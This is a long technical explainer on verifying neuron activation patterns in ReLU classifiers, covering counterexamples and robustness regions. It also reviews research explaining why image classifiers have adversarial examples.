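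Bisection finds one change of label and can miss others on the same line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method that finds all of them. Along a straight line, the sum in each first-layer neuron is a linear function of t, so it crosses zero at most once. If the sum is q at one end and r at the other, with opposite signs, it crosses zero at the fraction q/(q − r) of the way along. The method cuts the line at every crossing. The next layer's sums are linear on each piece, so the method repeats the procedure there. On the toy line, the sum for N21 goes from 1 to −0.9, so it crosses zero at 1/1.9, or t = 0.526. After the last layer, the scores are linear on each piece, and simple algebra gives every point where the label changes.

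Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on an ACAS Xu network, varying the distance to an aircraft approaching head-on. They found a stretch of "strong left" within a range where the advisory was otherwise "weak left". Plots made from evenly spaced samples did not show it. The method often takes only seconds, even on networks with more than 60,000 neurons, and they suggest using it to search for counterexamples before running a full verifier.

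### How far away a counterexample can be

The counterexample (4, 3) is about 1.2 from the nearest input with label 1, while (400, 300), a counterexample to the same candidate, is about 118 from the nearest such input. The toy network's neurons add no constants, so multiplying an input by 100 multiplies every neuron's value and every score by 100 without changing any on/off state or the label. The region that {N11 on} describes extends to infinity, and so does the part of it with label 2. A decision pattern alone therefore doesn't limit how far a counterexample can be from the nearest input with label 1.

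A verifier stops searching when it finds any input that meets the query's conditions, so the counterexample it returns may not be the closest one. The counterexample (4, 3) is 4 away from (1, −1) in L-infinity distance, but {N11 on} has much closer ones. The input (0.02, 0.015) satisfies the candidate, gets label 2, and is only 1.015 away. No counterexample exists at a distance of 1 or less.

A query can restrict the search to counterexamples near a known input by combining the pattern with a box around that input. Any counterexample found then lies within the box's radius, and a proof means that no counterexample to the pattern exists within that radius. The argument for potential adversarial examples would be much stronger for counterexamples found this way.

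Pixel values in real images are bounded, but the bounds do not help much. If each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit runs from 0 to 1, two images can be up to 28 apart in L2, which is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether the counterexamples in the 2019 experiments were close to real digits. Gopinath and colleagues describe the counterexamples as close in Euclidean distance to inputs with other labels. They illustrate this by printing several original pictures beside counterexamples to patterns that contain those pictures, but they report no distances and give no baseline, such as the usual distance between two pictures of different digits.

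Bisection can produce pairs that are much closer together, but the images it produces may not resemble anything real. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, paired up random training images from two classes and bisected between them until the network gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities, with a difference of less than 0.0001. The results were blends of both images. On a collection of clothing pictures, for example, they contained both a pair of trousers and a pullover. (*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) uses the same kind of search to find decision boundary points for classifiers with two classes.)

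The search also failed on many pairs, succeeding on only 12% to 79% of them depending on the network and the images. It failed because it stopped whenever a midpoint got a third label. This would not be a problem for a candidate property, where the only question is whether an input gets the promised label.

Karimi and colleagues got better images by choosing better endpoints for the bisection. Their method makes an adversarial example from a training image, then alters that example slightly until the network gives it the original label again. It bisects between these two altered images, which are close to each other and to a real image, so the result is too. The success rate was between 71% and 99%. A counterexample to a decision pattern comes with no nearby real image to start from, so bisecting between it and a distant training image is more like bisecting between randomly paired images.

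### Patterns at a hidden layer

For a layer property, even the line between the two inputs may leave the pattern. A small network with one input shows what can go wrong:

h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, −x)

g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1), g2 = max(0, h1), g3 = max(0, h2)

score A = g3, score B = g2

Suppose the label is A for every negative x and B for every positive x, and the neuron g1 is on when x is below −1 or above 1. If the known inputs are all below −1, {g1 on} looks like a rule for label A. The verifier refutes it with x = 2, where g1 is on but the label is B. The inputs that satisfy the pattern form two separate pieces with a gap of 2 between them, and the label changes only at 0, which is in the gap. Bisecting between −2 and 2 finds a close pair of inputs with different labels around 0, but g1 is off for both, so they don't satisfy the pattern.

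In the 2025 paper on Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues instead describe counterexamples as close to inputs with other labels "in the representation space at layer l", the space of neuron values at the layer where the pattern applies. They also leave out the statement about similar meaning.

The change removes the problem with the gap, because a layer pattern is convex in this space. In the small network, x = −2 gives the values (1, 0, 2) for g1, g2 and g3, and x = 2 gives (1, 2, 0). Every point on the line between these two has g1 on. But no input produces the midpoint, (1, 1, 1), because g2 and g3 are never on together. The bisection argument again finds two close points on either side of a change of label, but these points may not correspond to any inputs.

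The pattern doesn't limit distance in the space of neuron values either. A neuron counts as on whether its value is 0.001 or 1,000. For example, x = 2000 gives (1999, 2000, 0), which still satisfies {g1 on}. So the 2025 wording has the same gap as the 2019 one. A counterexample is close in neuron values only if the query also restricts those values, as Prophecy does when it tries to prove a rule.

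### The edge of a region and the change of label

A failed attempt to widen a proved region can wrongly suggest that the label changes just outside it. The region's edge may be only an activation boundary, where a neuron switches between on and off, rather than a decision boundary, where the label changes.

In the toy network, the region for {N11 on, N12 off} has two edges, and label 1 stops winning at only one of them. The first edge is the line x1 + x2 = 0, with x1 positive. N12 turns on there, but label 1 still wins on the other side, for example at (2, −1.9), just outside the region. The second edge is the line x1 = x2, with both inputs negative. N11 turns off there and both scores become 0, so label 1 no longer wins. Dropping the condition on N12 allowed counterexamples, but they begin well beyond the edge that condition created.

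A decision boundary can also run through a set of inputs where no neuron switches, as it does at x = 4/3 in the one-input network from Anderson and colleagues.

Croce and colleagues use the distances to both kinds of boundary to obtain a guarantee around an input without running a verifier. Close to the input, every neuron's sum is a linear function V·x + a. The sum reaches zero on a flat surface, whose distance from the input is

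|V·x + a| / ‖V‖.

For L2 distance, ‖V‖ is the ordinary length of V. For L-infinity distance, it is the sum of the absolute values of V's entries. Let dB be the smallest such distance over all neurons. Let dD be the smallest distance when the expected label's lead over each other class takes the place of the neuron's sum. There are two possibilities:

- If dD is at most dB, the nearest change of label is exactly dD away. The network is linear as far as that point, so the calculation is exact.
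- If dB is smaller, the label cannot change within dB, but the calculation does not show how much further away the change is.

Both cases occur in the one-input network. At x = 2, A leads by 3x − 4 = 2 with a slope of 3, so dD is 2/3. The nearest activation boundary is at x = 1, so dB is 1. Because dD is smaller, the nearest change of label is exactly 2/3 away, at 4/3. At x = 0, the second neuron turns off at −1/2, so dB is 1/2. B's lead is constant there, so the linear formula gives no decision boundary. The guarantee extends only 1/2, although the nearest change of label is 4/3 away. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) distinguishes the same two cases and uses the smaller distance as its certificate.

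In normally trained networks, activation boundaries tend to be much closer to an input than the nearest point where the label changes. Croce and colleagues found that the linear pieces of these networks are too small for dB to be a meaningful guarantee. They added a training penalty that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training inputs. After this training, the exact case applied to up to 99% of test inputs on some datasets.

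Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments suggest how many activation boundaries can lie between an image and an adversarial example. They made adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the network's error most. They then divided the line from each image to its adversarial counterpart into pieces on which the network is linear. The line typically crossed many pieces, and on normally trained networks it tended to cross more than a line in a random direction.

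An adversarial example can be very close to its original and still have a different activation signature, so a verifier that searches only the original's signature would miss it. Dropping conditions from the signature allows the search to include such examples, but it can also let in distant counterexamples like (400, 300), because inputs that share a pattern aren't necessarily close.

### Narrowing a candidate after a counterexample

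A counterexample can also help find a better candidate, a process verification researchers call counterexample-guided refinement. The 2019 work uses this name for its two steps for narrowing a decision-tree candidate. The second step copies the states of one supporting input.

These steps respond to the existence of a counterexample but ignore its contents. Suppose the verifier refutes {N11 on} with (4, 3). Narrowing to the neuron states at (1, −1) gives a pattern that the verifier can prove, but the method could equally pick (1, 0) as its supporting input. Both neurons are on at (1, 0) and at (4, 3), so the same counterexample refutes the narrowed pattern, and the method discards it. Checking the narrowed pattern against (4, 3) first would have avoided a call to the verifier, and the method could then have tried (1, −1).

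Gopinath and colleagues mention an alternative that does use the counterexample, which is to add it to the data and train the tree again. Their own illustration of the decision tree shows what difference this can make, since its five inputs happen to include (4, 3):

| Input | N11 | N12 | Label 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
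| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) have the same states but different labels, so no pure path can include them. The tree instead yields {N11 on, N12 off}, which the verifier can prove. But each new tree may fail on some other input, and Gopinath and colleagues warn that the process may require too many calls to the verifier.

When a counterexample is spurious, refinement changes the approximation of the network but not the property. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) starts with linear bounds on a network and looks for a region of the over-approximation that violates the property. If it finds one, it uses linear programming to tighten the limits on the inputs and undecided neurons within that region, then computes new bounds from them, aiming to show that no real input corresponds to the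 region. A real counterexample to a decision pattern can't be removed this way, because the candidate is false and has to shrink.

### The proof loop in Prophecy

Prophecy automates the cycle of proving and narrowing. For a given label, it picks the rule with the largest support. It limits the proof to ranges taken from the supporting inputs, which form two boxes, one of input values and one of neuron values. The neuron box lies inside the rule's pattern, because a neuron that is on for every supporting input has a lowest value above zero, and one that is off for all of them has a highest value of zero or less.

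The tool then sends the Marabou verifier a separate query for each of the other labels. For the digit 5, for example, it asks whether any input within the boxes gets a higher score for 0 than for 5, then does the same for 1, and so on. If no such input exists, the tool crosses that label off its list. If a query returns a counterexample or times out, the label stays on the list for the next round. There are up to three rounds:

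| Round | Inputs allowed | Neuron values allowed at the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the box around all supporting inputs | the box around their neuron values |
| 2 | the same box | exactly the values of one supporting input |
| 3 | that one input | exactly its values |

A proof in the first round covers everything in the boxes, with ties as the only gap. The queries, as the paper states them, test for a strictly higher score, so an input on which 5 and 3 score equally would not count as a counterexample.

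The third round proves almost nothing, since it covers a single known input whose label can be found by running the network once. Gopinath and colleagues include the round because it always succeeds, which guarantees that the loop ends.

The second round adds little, because the later layers depend only on the neuron values at the chosen layer. Fixing those values also fixes the scores, so every input that produces those values gets the same label as the supporting input. The solver may take a long time to prove this, but the result is certain in advance. The last narrowing step in the 2019 method was less restrictive because it fixed only the on/off states, so each active neuron could still take any positive value.

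The round a proof came from therefore matters. The algorithm as printed returns "true" and an empty list of remaining labels whichever round succeeds, so a user who saw only this result could not tell whether the proof covers a whole region or only one image.

The boxes limit how far away a counterexample can be, but the limit is loose for images. Each pixel can take any value between the lowest and highest found among the supporting images, so a pixel that is black in one and white in another can have any brightness. Each pixel also varies independently, so the box contains pictures that combine the left side of one digit with the right side of another, or that look like noise. A counterexample from the first round must also have neuron values within the ranges of the supporting images. The 2025 claim about distance needs this restriction, but even with it, the counterexample need not be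 close to any one of those images.

Neither of the tool's two runs on handwritten digits produced a counterexample. The tool proved the rule for the digit 5 in the first round. For the digit 2, it ruled out the labels 4 to 9 in the first round, but the queries for 0, 1 and 3 timed out.

The partial result for the digit 2 still guarantees that every input in the boxes scores at least as high for 2 as for any digit from 4 to 9, so 7, for example, cannot be the single highest-scoring digit for any input there. *DeepSafe* (2017) uses guarantees of this kind. It calls a region safe with respect to a target label if the network gives that label to no input in the region, even if other changes of label remain possible. This can be useful when some mistakes are much worse than others.

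The three timeouts provide no candidate adversarial examples and no evidence that the region is free of them. Running the network once on each held-out image that satisfied the rule for 2 but was not correctly labelled 2 is a quicker test that might have helped. The network may have labelled some of these images 2 when they showed another digit, which would not contradict the rule, because the rule concerns only the network's own label. But any image within the boxes that the network labelled as something other than 2 is a counterexample.

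## Why can inputs with the same pattern of active neurons get different labels?

The argument that counterexamples are potential adversarial examples also rests on the assumption that inputs with the same decision pattern are similar in meaning. Gopinath and colleagues hope that patterns at a hidden layer will group inputs that are "semantically similar in the eye of the network".

Following the same pattern means only that the listed neurons are in the same on/off state for both inputs, whether or not people would see the inputs as alike. In one experiment, Gopinath and colleagues took a picture of a 1 that the network had labelled 2, extracted a pattern from it, and found a box of images that satisfy the pattern. Images drawn from the box are also mislabelled as 2.

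How much two inputs have in common also depends on how many neurons the pattern lists. Every input follows a pattern that lists none. In the toy network with two inputs, the full activation signatures of three inputs are:

| Input | N11 | N12 | N21 | N22 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | on | off | on | off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | on | off | 1 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | off | on | 2 |

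All three inputs follow {N11 on}, but only the last two follow {N11 on, N12 on}. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) treats similarity as a matter of degree, measuring it as the share of all hidden neurons that are in the same state for both inputs. By this measure, (1, 0) has a similarity of 3/4 to (1, −1) and 1/2 to (4, 3). The method uses the measure to decide which training examples to examine first, so it only has to be a useful guide.

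### What on/off states leave out

The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) agree on every neuron in the first layer and still get different labels. A pattern records whether a neuron's output is positive but not how large it is, and the second layer uses the size. N11 outputs 1 for both inputs, while N12 outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 7 for (4, 3). When both neurons are on, the label depends on the ratio N11/N12:

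- Above 0.4, N21 is on and the label is 1.
- Below 0.2, N22 is on and the label is 2.
- From 0.2 to 0.4, both are off and the scores tie.

The ratio is 1 for (1, 0) and about 0.14 for (4, 3).

The example also shows that fixing the states of neurons in one layer still allows those in later layers to vary. N21 and N22 each change state between the two inputs, so a pattern that included either neuron would distinguish the inputs. In this network, inputs that match on every neuron always get the same label, because N21 and N22 are never on together and whichever is on determines the label.

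In other networks, even a full signature can allow two labels, as in the one-input network whose label changes at 4/3 without any neuron switching. A simpler example has one input and one hidden neuron:

h = max(0, x), score 1 = h, score 2 = 1

The label is 2 for x = 0.99 and 1 for x = 1.01. The only neuron is active for both inputs, so no pattern can separate them. Separating them requires a condition on the scores, such as the one that iterative relaxation sometimes adds.

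### Mining a pattern for a whole class

These examples show that inputs with the same pattern can get different labels, but not how often this happens in trained networks. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) looked for one pattern per class that most images of the class follow and other images do not.

The method runs all the training images of a class through the network and counts how often each neuron is on. A number δ (delta) between 0.5 and 1 sets the tolerance. The pattern lists a neuron as on if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, and as off if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them. All other neurons can be either on or off.

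A small network that they trained on 20 points in the plane shows how this works. It has six neurons, and the ten points of one class produce three combinations of states:

| States of neurons 1 to 6 | Points |
|---|---|
| on, on, off, off, on, off | 7 |
| off, on, off, off, on, off | 2 |
| on, on, off, off, on, on | 1 |

With δ = 1, the pattern lists only neurons 2 to 5, whose states never vary, and all ten points follow it. With δ = 0.8, the pattern also lists neuron 1 as on (true of eight points) and neuron 6 as off (true of nine). Only seven points follow this pattern, so lowering δ makes the pattern stricter. The share of points that follow the pattern can be smaller than δ because δ applies to each neuron separately, and different points can be exceptions for different neurons.

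On the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the effect is large. The last two columns add up the counts for all ten digits:

| δ | Zeros that follow the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other digits that follow it | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
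| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1.00, nearly every image follows its own digit's pattern, and matches with the wrong pattern are rare. Lowering δ to 0.99 removes most of the wrong matches but also a fifth of the right ones. At 0.90 there are no wrong matches, but the patterns cover only 8% of the images.

These counts compare patterns with true labels, so a wrong match isn't a counterexample if the network also gives the image the pattern's label. The network does this for every wrong match that Geng and colleagues show, and they think many of these images are mislabeled. The table therefore shows that patterns correlate with digits, but not how often the network gives different labels to inputs with the same pattern.

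### Checking the mined patterns

Geng and colleagues checked whether any input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. No input can if one pattern lists a neuron as on and the other lists it as off. For pairs without such a conflict, they used the Marabou verifier to search for an input that follows both patterns. At δ = 1.00, they could construct one for every pair of digits.

An input that follows the patterns for both 3 and 8 can get only one label, so it is a counterexample to at least one of the two patterns. Every pair of patterns has such an input, so at least nine of the ten don't guarantee their digit, even though 97% of test images follow the right pattern and few follow a wrong one.

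The patterns are also less specific to their digits than the table suggests. Geng and colleagues measured how many of the neurons in each digit's pattern also appear in another digit's. At δ = 1.00, the overlap with the most similar digit was between 93% and 98%. These shared neurons must have the same states in both patterns for any input to follow both. Most of the neuron states in the pattern for a 3 therefore also appear in the pattern for some other digit. In later work on minimal patterns, they say that patterns mined this way contain many redundant neurons.

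At δ = 0.99, provably no input follows the patterns of two different digits at once. This doesn't prove that every input that follows the pattern for 9 gets the label 9. Checking that takes a separate query, and Marabou found an input that follows the 0.99 pattern for 9 but gets the label 4.

Marabou did verify the 0.99 pattern for the digit 1, proving that every possible image that follows it gets the label 1, however far that image is from a known one. The headline figure that a verified pattern covers up to 84% of test images comes from this digit alone, where 959 of the 1,135 test images follow the pattern. The share that follows the 0.99 pattern is lower for the other nine digits, between 71% and 82%.

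Geng and colleagues contrast the 84% with 0% for boxes around training images. One test image of a 1 is 0.53 from the nearest training image in L-infinity distance, but that training image has an adversarial example only 0.2 away, so no robust box around it can reach the test image. The comparison depends partly on the choice of distance. L-infinity counts only the largest change, so shifting the edge of a pen stroke by one pixel can put two very similar digits far apart.

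### Close counterexamples with the same pattern

The same experiments include counterexamples that are close to a known input and follow its class's pattern, as the 2019 argument requires. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images known to have adversarial examples nearby. They used Marabou to search only inputs within 0.05 of each image that followed the pattern for its label. At δ = 1.00, the search found counterexamples for five of the seven images. It proved one image robust against every other label and timed out on the last.

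With the 0.99 patterns, Marabou proved all seven images robust at the same radius. For these images, no input within 0.05 per pixel of the original both followed the pattern that most images of the digit follow and got another label. The known adversarial examples still exist, so each must break the stricter pattern in at least one neuron. This is evidence against using a shared pattern as the mark of an adversarial example.

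At a radius of 0.3, six of the seven images were still robust with the 0.99 patterns. The exception was the image of a 9, where the search found the counterexample labelled 4.

Geng and colleagues got weaker results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, using a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. No neuron had the same state for every training image of a class, so no pattern existed at δ = 1.00. They used 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 instead, again on seven images with known adversarial examples. With δ = 0.90, they verified three of the seven at a radius of 0.12, ten times the previously verifiable radius. One image had a counterexample at every δ and radius they tried, even at a radius of 0.012.

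Each of these proofs rules out only one of the nine wrong labels, the next in the numbering of the classes. Geng and colleagues also say that the larger radius makes the input space 10^3072 times bigger. That is the ratio of the two boxes' volumes, but the proof covers only the part of the larger box that follows the pattern. They do not report how many photographs follow a 0.90 pattern, though only 8% of handwritten digit images did.

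Even inputs that are close and follow the pattern may not be recognizable images. In the version published in 2023, Geng and colleagues say that the larger boxes contain both good images and "garbage" ones. They would treat a good image with the wrong label as an adversarial example, and a garbage image as a reason to refine the pattern.

### Do the states or the values carry the class?

If a network's labels depended almost entirely on which neurons are on, inputs with the same full signature would rarely get different labels. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Sign Code* by splitting each neuron's output into a sign and a size. For ReLU neurons, the sign is the same as the on/off state. They also tested smoother activation functions, whose outputs can be negative.

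One experiment discarded the sizes of the neurons' values and classified each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar signs in the last hidden layer. Across 540 models trained on digits and small photographs, the vote was about as accurate as the full network when the network was deep and wide enough, but considerably less accurate when it was shallow or narrow. The vote also needs only roughly similar signs, whereas a decision pattern requires an exact match on every listed neuron.

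Another experiment changed the signs and sizes separately. Reversing 20% of the signs in each hidden layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. Replacing every size with a random number, while holding every sign at its original value, left residual networks (which add a layer's input to its output) with 93% to 95% accuracy. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU neurons by about 36 percentage points.

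This comparison probably makes the sizes seem less important than they are. Forcing the signs to stay the same protects later layers from wrong sizes in earlier ones. In the toy network, the sizes of N11 and N12 decide whether N21 is on, so forcing N21 to keep its original state preserves most of the information in those sizes. Reversing a sign is also harsher than an ordinary change of state. A ReLU neuron that outputs 3 would output −3, a value it can never produce, whereas a neuron that switches off in normal use passes through zero.

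Göring and colleagues also explain when the sizes can change the label. They replace each neuron's size with its average over inputs for which the neuron has the same sign, and split every score into two parts:

score = score computed from the signs and average sizes + remainder

Suppose the known inputs to the network with h = max(0, x) are 0.99 and 1.01. The average size of h is 1, so the first part of score 1 is 1 for both inputs, which equals score 2. The remainders, −0.01 and 0.01, therefore determine the label.

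If the neurons' signs favour one label on average, the lead computed from the signs grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The remainders partly cancel, so their total grows at most with the square root of that number. Making the layer 100 times wider therefore makes the lead about ten times larger relative to the remainder. This did not happen in networks with one hidden layer, even with 4,096 neurons, because their signs did not consistently favour one label.

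Even for networks deep and wide enough to show the effect, Göring and colleagues require only that the labels computed from signs and average sizes differ from the network's own on fewer than 10% of inputs. Their result is also an average over typical images, whereas a verifier searches for any exception. Most of the networks in the 2019 decision-pattern experiments were small, so the sizes may well matter more in those networks.

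Another experiment suggests that class-wide patterns will be hard to find in ordinary image classifiers. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) measured the share of CIFAR-10 deer photographs for which each neuron's output exceeded a threshold. In an ordinary residual network, these shares did not cluster near 0% and 100%, so many neurons were above the threshold for some deer and below it for others. The shares did cluster in a network trained to produce binary codes. The result for the ordinary network is compatible with the success of the vote, since images can agree on most neurons without all agreeing on any particular one. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) accordingly estimates a set of likely signatures for each digit instead of a single one.

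A pattern can also fit the known inputs by chance, especially when the network has many neurons and there are few inputs. In the Prophecy paper, Gopinath and colleagues applied their tool to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 497 photographs of cars and trucks and 263,168 neuron values for each. The tool learned a rule that uses thresholds on six of these values to predict when CLIP will classify a photograph correctly. CLIP correctly classified all 277 training photographs that satisfied the rule, but only 67% of the test photographs that did. The reported percentages imply that CLIP correctly classified 100 of the 149 test photographs overall, which is also 67%, so the rule did no better than picking test photographs at random.

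## Why can inputs that look the same to people get different labels?

An adversarial example has to look like its original to people, whichever neurons it turns on. Researchers have proposed many reasons why a network would still label the two images differently. Four of the main ones also have consequences for how large a robustness region can be, and all four can be true at once.

### Small changes that add up

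In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed simple arithmetic. Take a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, and let an attacker change every input by an amount e. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change pushes the score the same way:

change in score = e × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

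For a digit image with 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and e = 0.1, the score changes by 0.1 × 78.4 = 7.84, even though no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the range from black to white.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically changes by only 0.1 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.28. Random changes are therefore a poor substitute for an attack, even in training. An attack with e = 0.25 made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers mislabel 89.4% of the altered images. Training on images with random changes of that size lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on attacked images, called adversarial training, lowered it to 17.9%.

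The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear around the image and takes a single step. Its success is the main evidence for this explanation, because one straight step would have little effect if the scores bent sharply near the image. The attack also works on models that aren't deep. A purely linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the attacked images wrong.

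Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the many linear pieces they found between an image and its adversarial example falsify the explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope, and the explanation only needs the slope to stay roughly constant. A bigger gap in the explanation is that its arithmetic does not account for why training would produce weights that respond to patterns people don't notice.

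For an exactly linear network, the formula Croce and colleagues use for the distance to a change of label gives the largest provable radius. If the expected label leads by 2, with the weights above, the L-infinity radius is 2/78.4, or about 0.026. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the same lead and average weight would give a radius 1/192 as large. However, the lead may also grow if the extra pixels carry evidence for the right label, so more pixels need not mean smaller regions.

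### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training might produce such weights because they help classify images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two classes are written as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes every image, within some limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

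Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, another is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and an attacker can change either by up to 0.1. The attacker can flip the sign of the second feature but not the first. Both features identify the animal perfectly on unaltered images, so ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for using the second.

To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. They then took each training image, picked another class, and used PGD to alter the image slightly until the network gave it that class's label. They replaced the true label with the new one, so that to people the whole training set looked mislabelled. Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels:

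| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered toward a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%.)

The last row, where the targets were fixed, gives the strongest evidence. With fixed targets, every dog might be labeled "frog". A network that learned what people see in those pictures would call the dogs in the test set frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the small alterations that also applies to ordinary images.

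The random-target result is slightly weaker evidence than the fixed-target result. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree with the critic Gabriel Goh that the alterations can also add a trace of robust features. With fixed targets, the robust features indicate the wrong label, so such traces can't explain the result.

### Bugs as well as features

Two other replies tested the experiment itself. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, then kept only the 18,768 training images it mislabeled, along with the wrong labels it gave them. A new network trained on those reached 49.7%. Wallace argues that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and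 that the 2019 experiment is a special case of this.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately, kept giving the original label. These examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. A network trained on the new examples got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples in the same set-up.

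Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also use Nakkiran's result against Wallace. Nakkiran's labels also matched a trained network's outputs, but they did not pass on the network's ability to classify ordinary images, so leaked labels alone can't account for the original result. The leaked information has to be a feature that works on ordinary data, as Ilyas and colleagues had proposed.

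Non-robust features look more like shortcuts for one kind of training than general knowledge about images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on images built to contain only non-robust features with networks trained on ordinary images. On a small version of ImageNet, training with labels on the non-robust images retained 64.5% of the usual accuracy. Contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image instead of using labels, retained only 7.4%. For images built from robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%.

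In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four extra copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starts. If an adversarial example for the original network hardly changed the copies' average output, they counted it as a bug. On an ordinary network, with no pixel value changed by more than 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between an image with the original label and one with the new label. When the limit was 8/255, the share was 0.2%. So bugs can be very close to an image, but PGD mostly uses features the networks share when larger changes are allowed.

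(The test assumes that copies of a network learn the same features. A useful feature that only one copy happened to learn would count as a bug.)

The two kinds also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%. The average L-infinity distance of the feature-based adversarial examples stayed at 0.013, about 3/255. In an adversarially trained network, that average was 0.051, about 13/255.

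Those distances are averages over images. Each image's own distance limits the region around it, because no proof can extend past a counterexample. Removing bugs can widen a region only until it reaches the nearest feature-based example. Widening it further requires a network that relies less on brittle features, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary one.

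When the data contain no brittle features, the limit on robustness comes entirely from training. Nakkiran built such a case from images that were all black or all white, with a little noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task can tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A neural network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had trained long enough to fit even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image.

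A verifier's counterexamples may well include more bugs than those PGD finds. PGD follows the slope of the scores, which depends heavily on the useful features, whereas a verifier accepts any input that breaks the property.

### Rare errors that are never far away

Adversarial examples might also result from ordinary mistakes. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task. A network classifies points in 500-dimensional space by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3.

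A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more. An attack that moved only along the inner sphere, so that the true label could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. That is very close for this sphere, where the closest pair among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

On a high-dimensional sphere, even a small region of errors can be close to most points, because most of the surface lies near the equator. Suppose a network gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and all the errors form a cap around the north pole. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, far from most points. In n dimensions, the height of a random point is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The highest 1% of points therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations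 up, which for n = 500 is a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, so the edge of the cap is near the equator too.

According to a known theorem, a cap keeps errors further from the other points, on average, than any other set of errors of the same size. The bound therefore holds for every classifier, and Gilmer and colleagues found that three quite different networks came near it. Doubling the average distance from 0.10 to 0.20 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

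For this task, the theorem sets an upper limit on the average L2 radius of provable regions around correctly labelled points. A better verifier can't raise this limit, and a new architecture can raise it only if it also makes fewer errors. The limit applies only to networks that make errors. A simpler network, with neurons that square their input, learned the task perfectly from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples.

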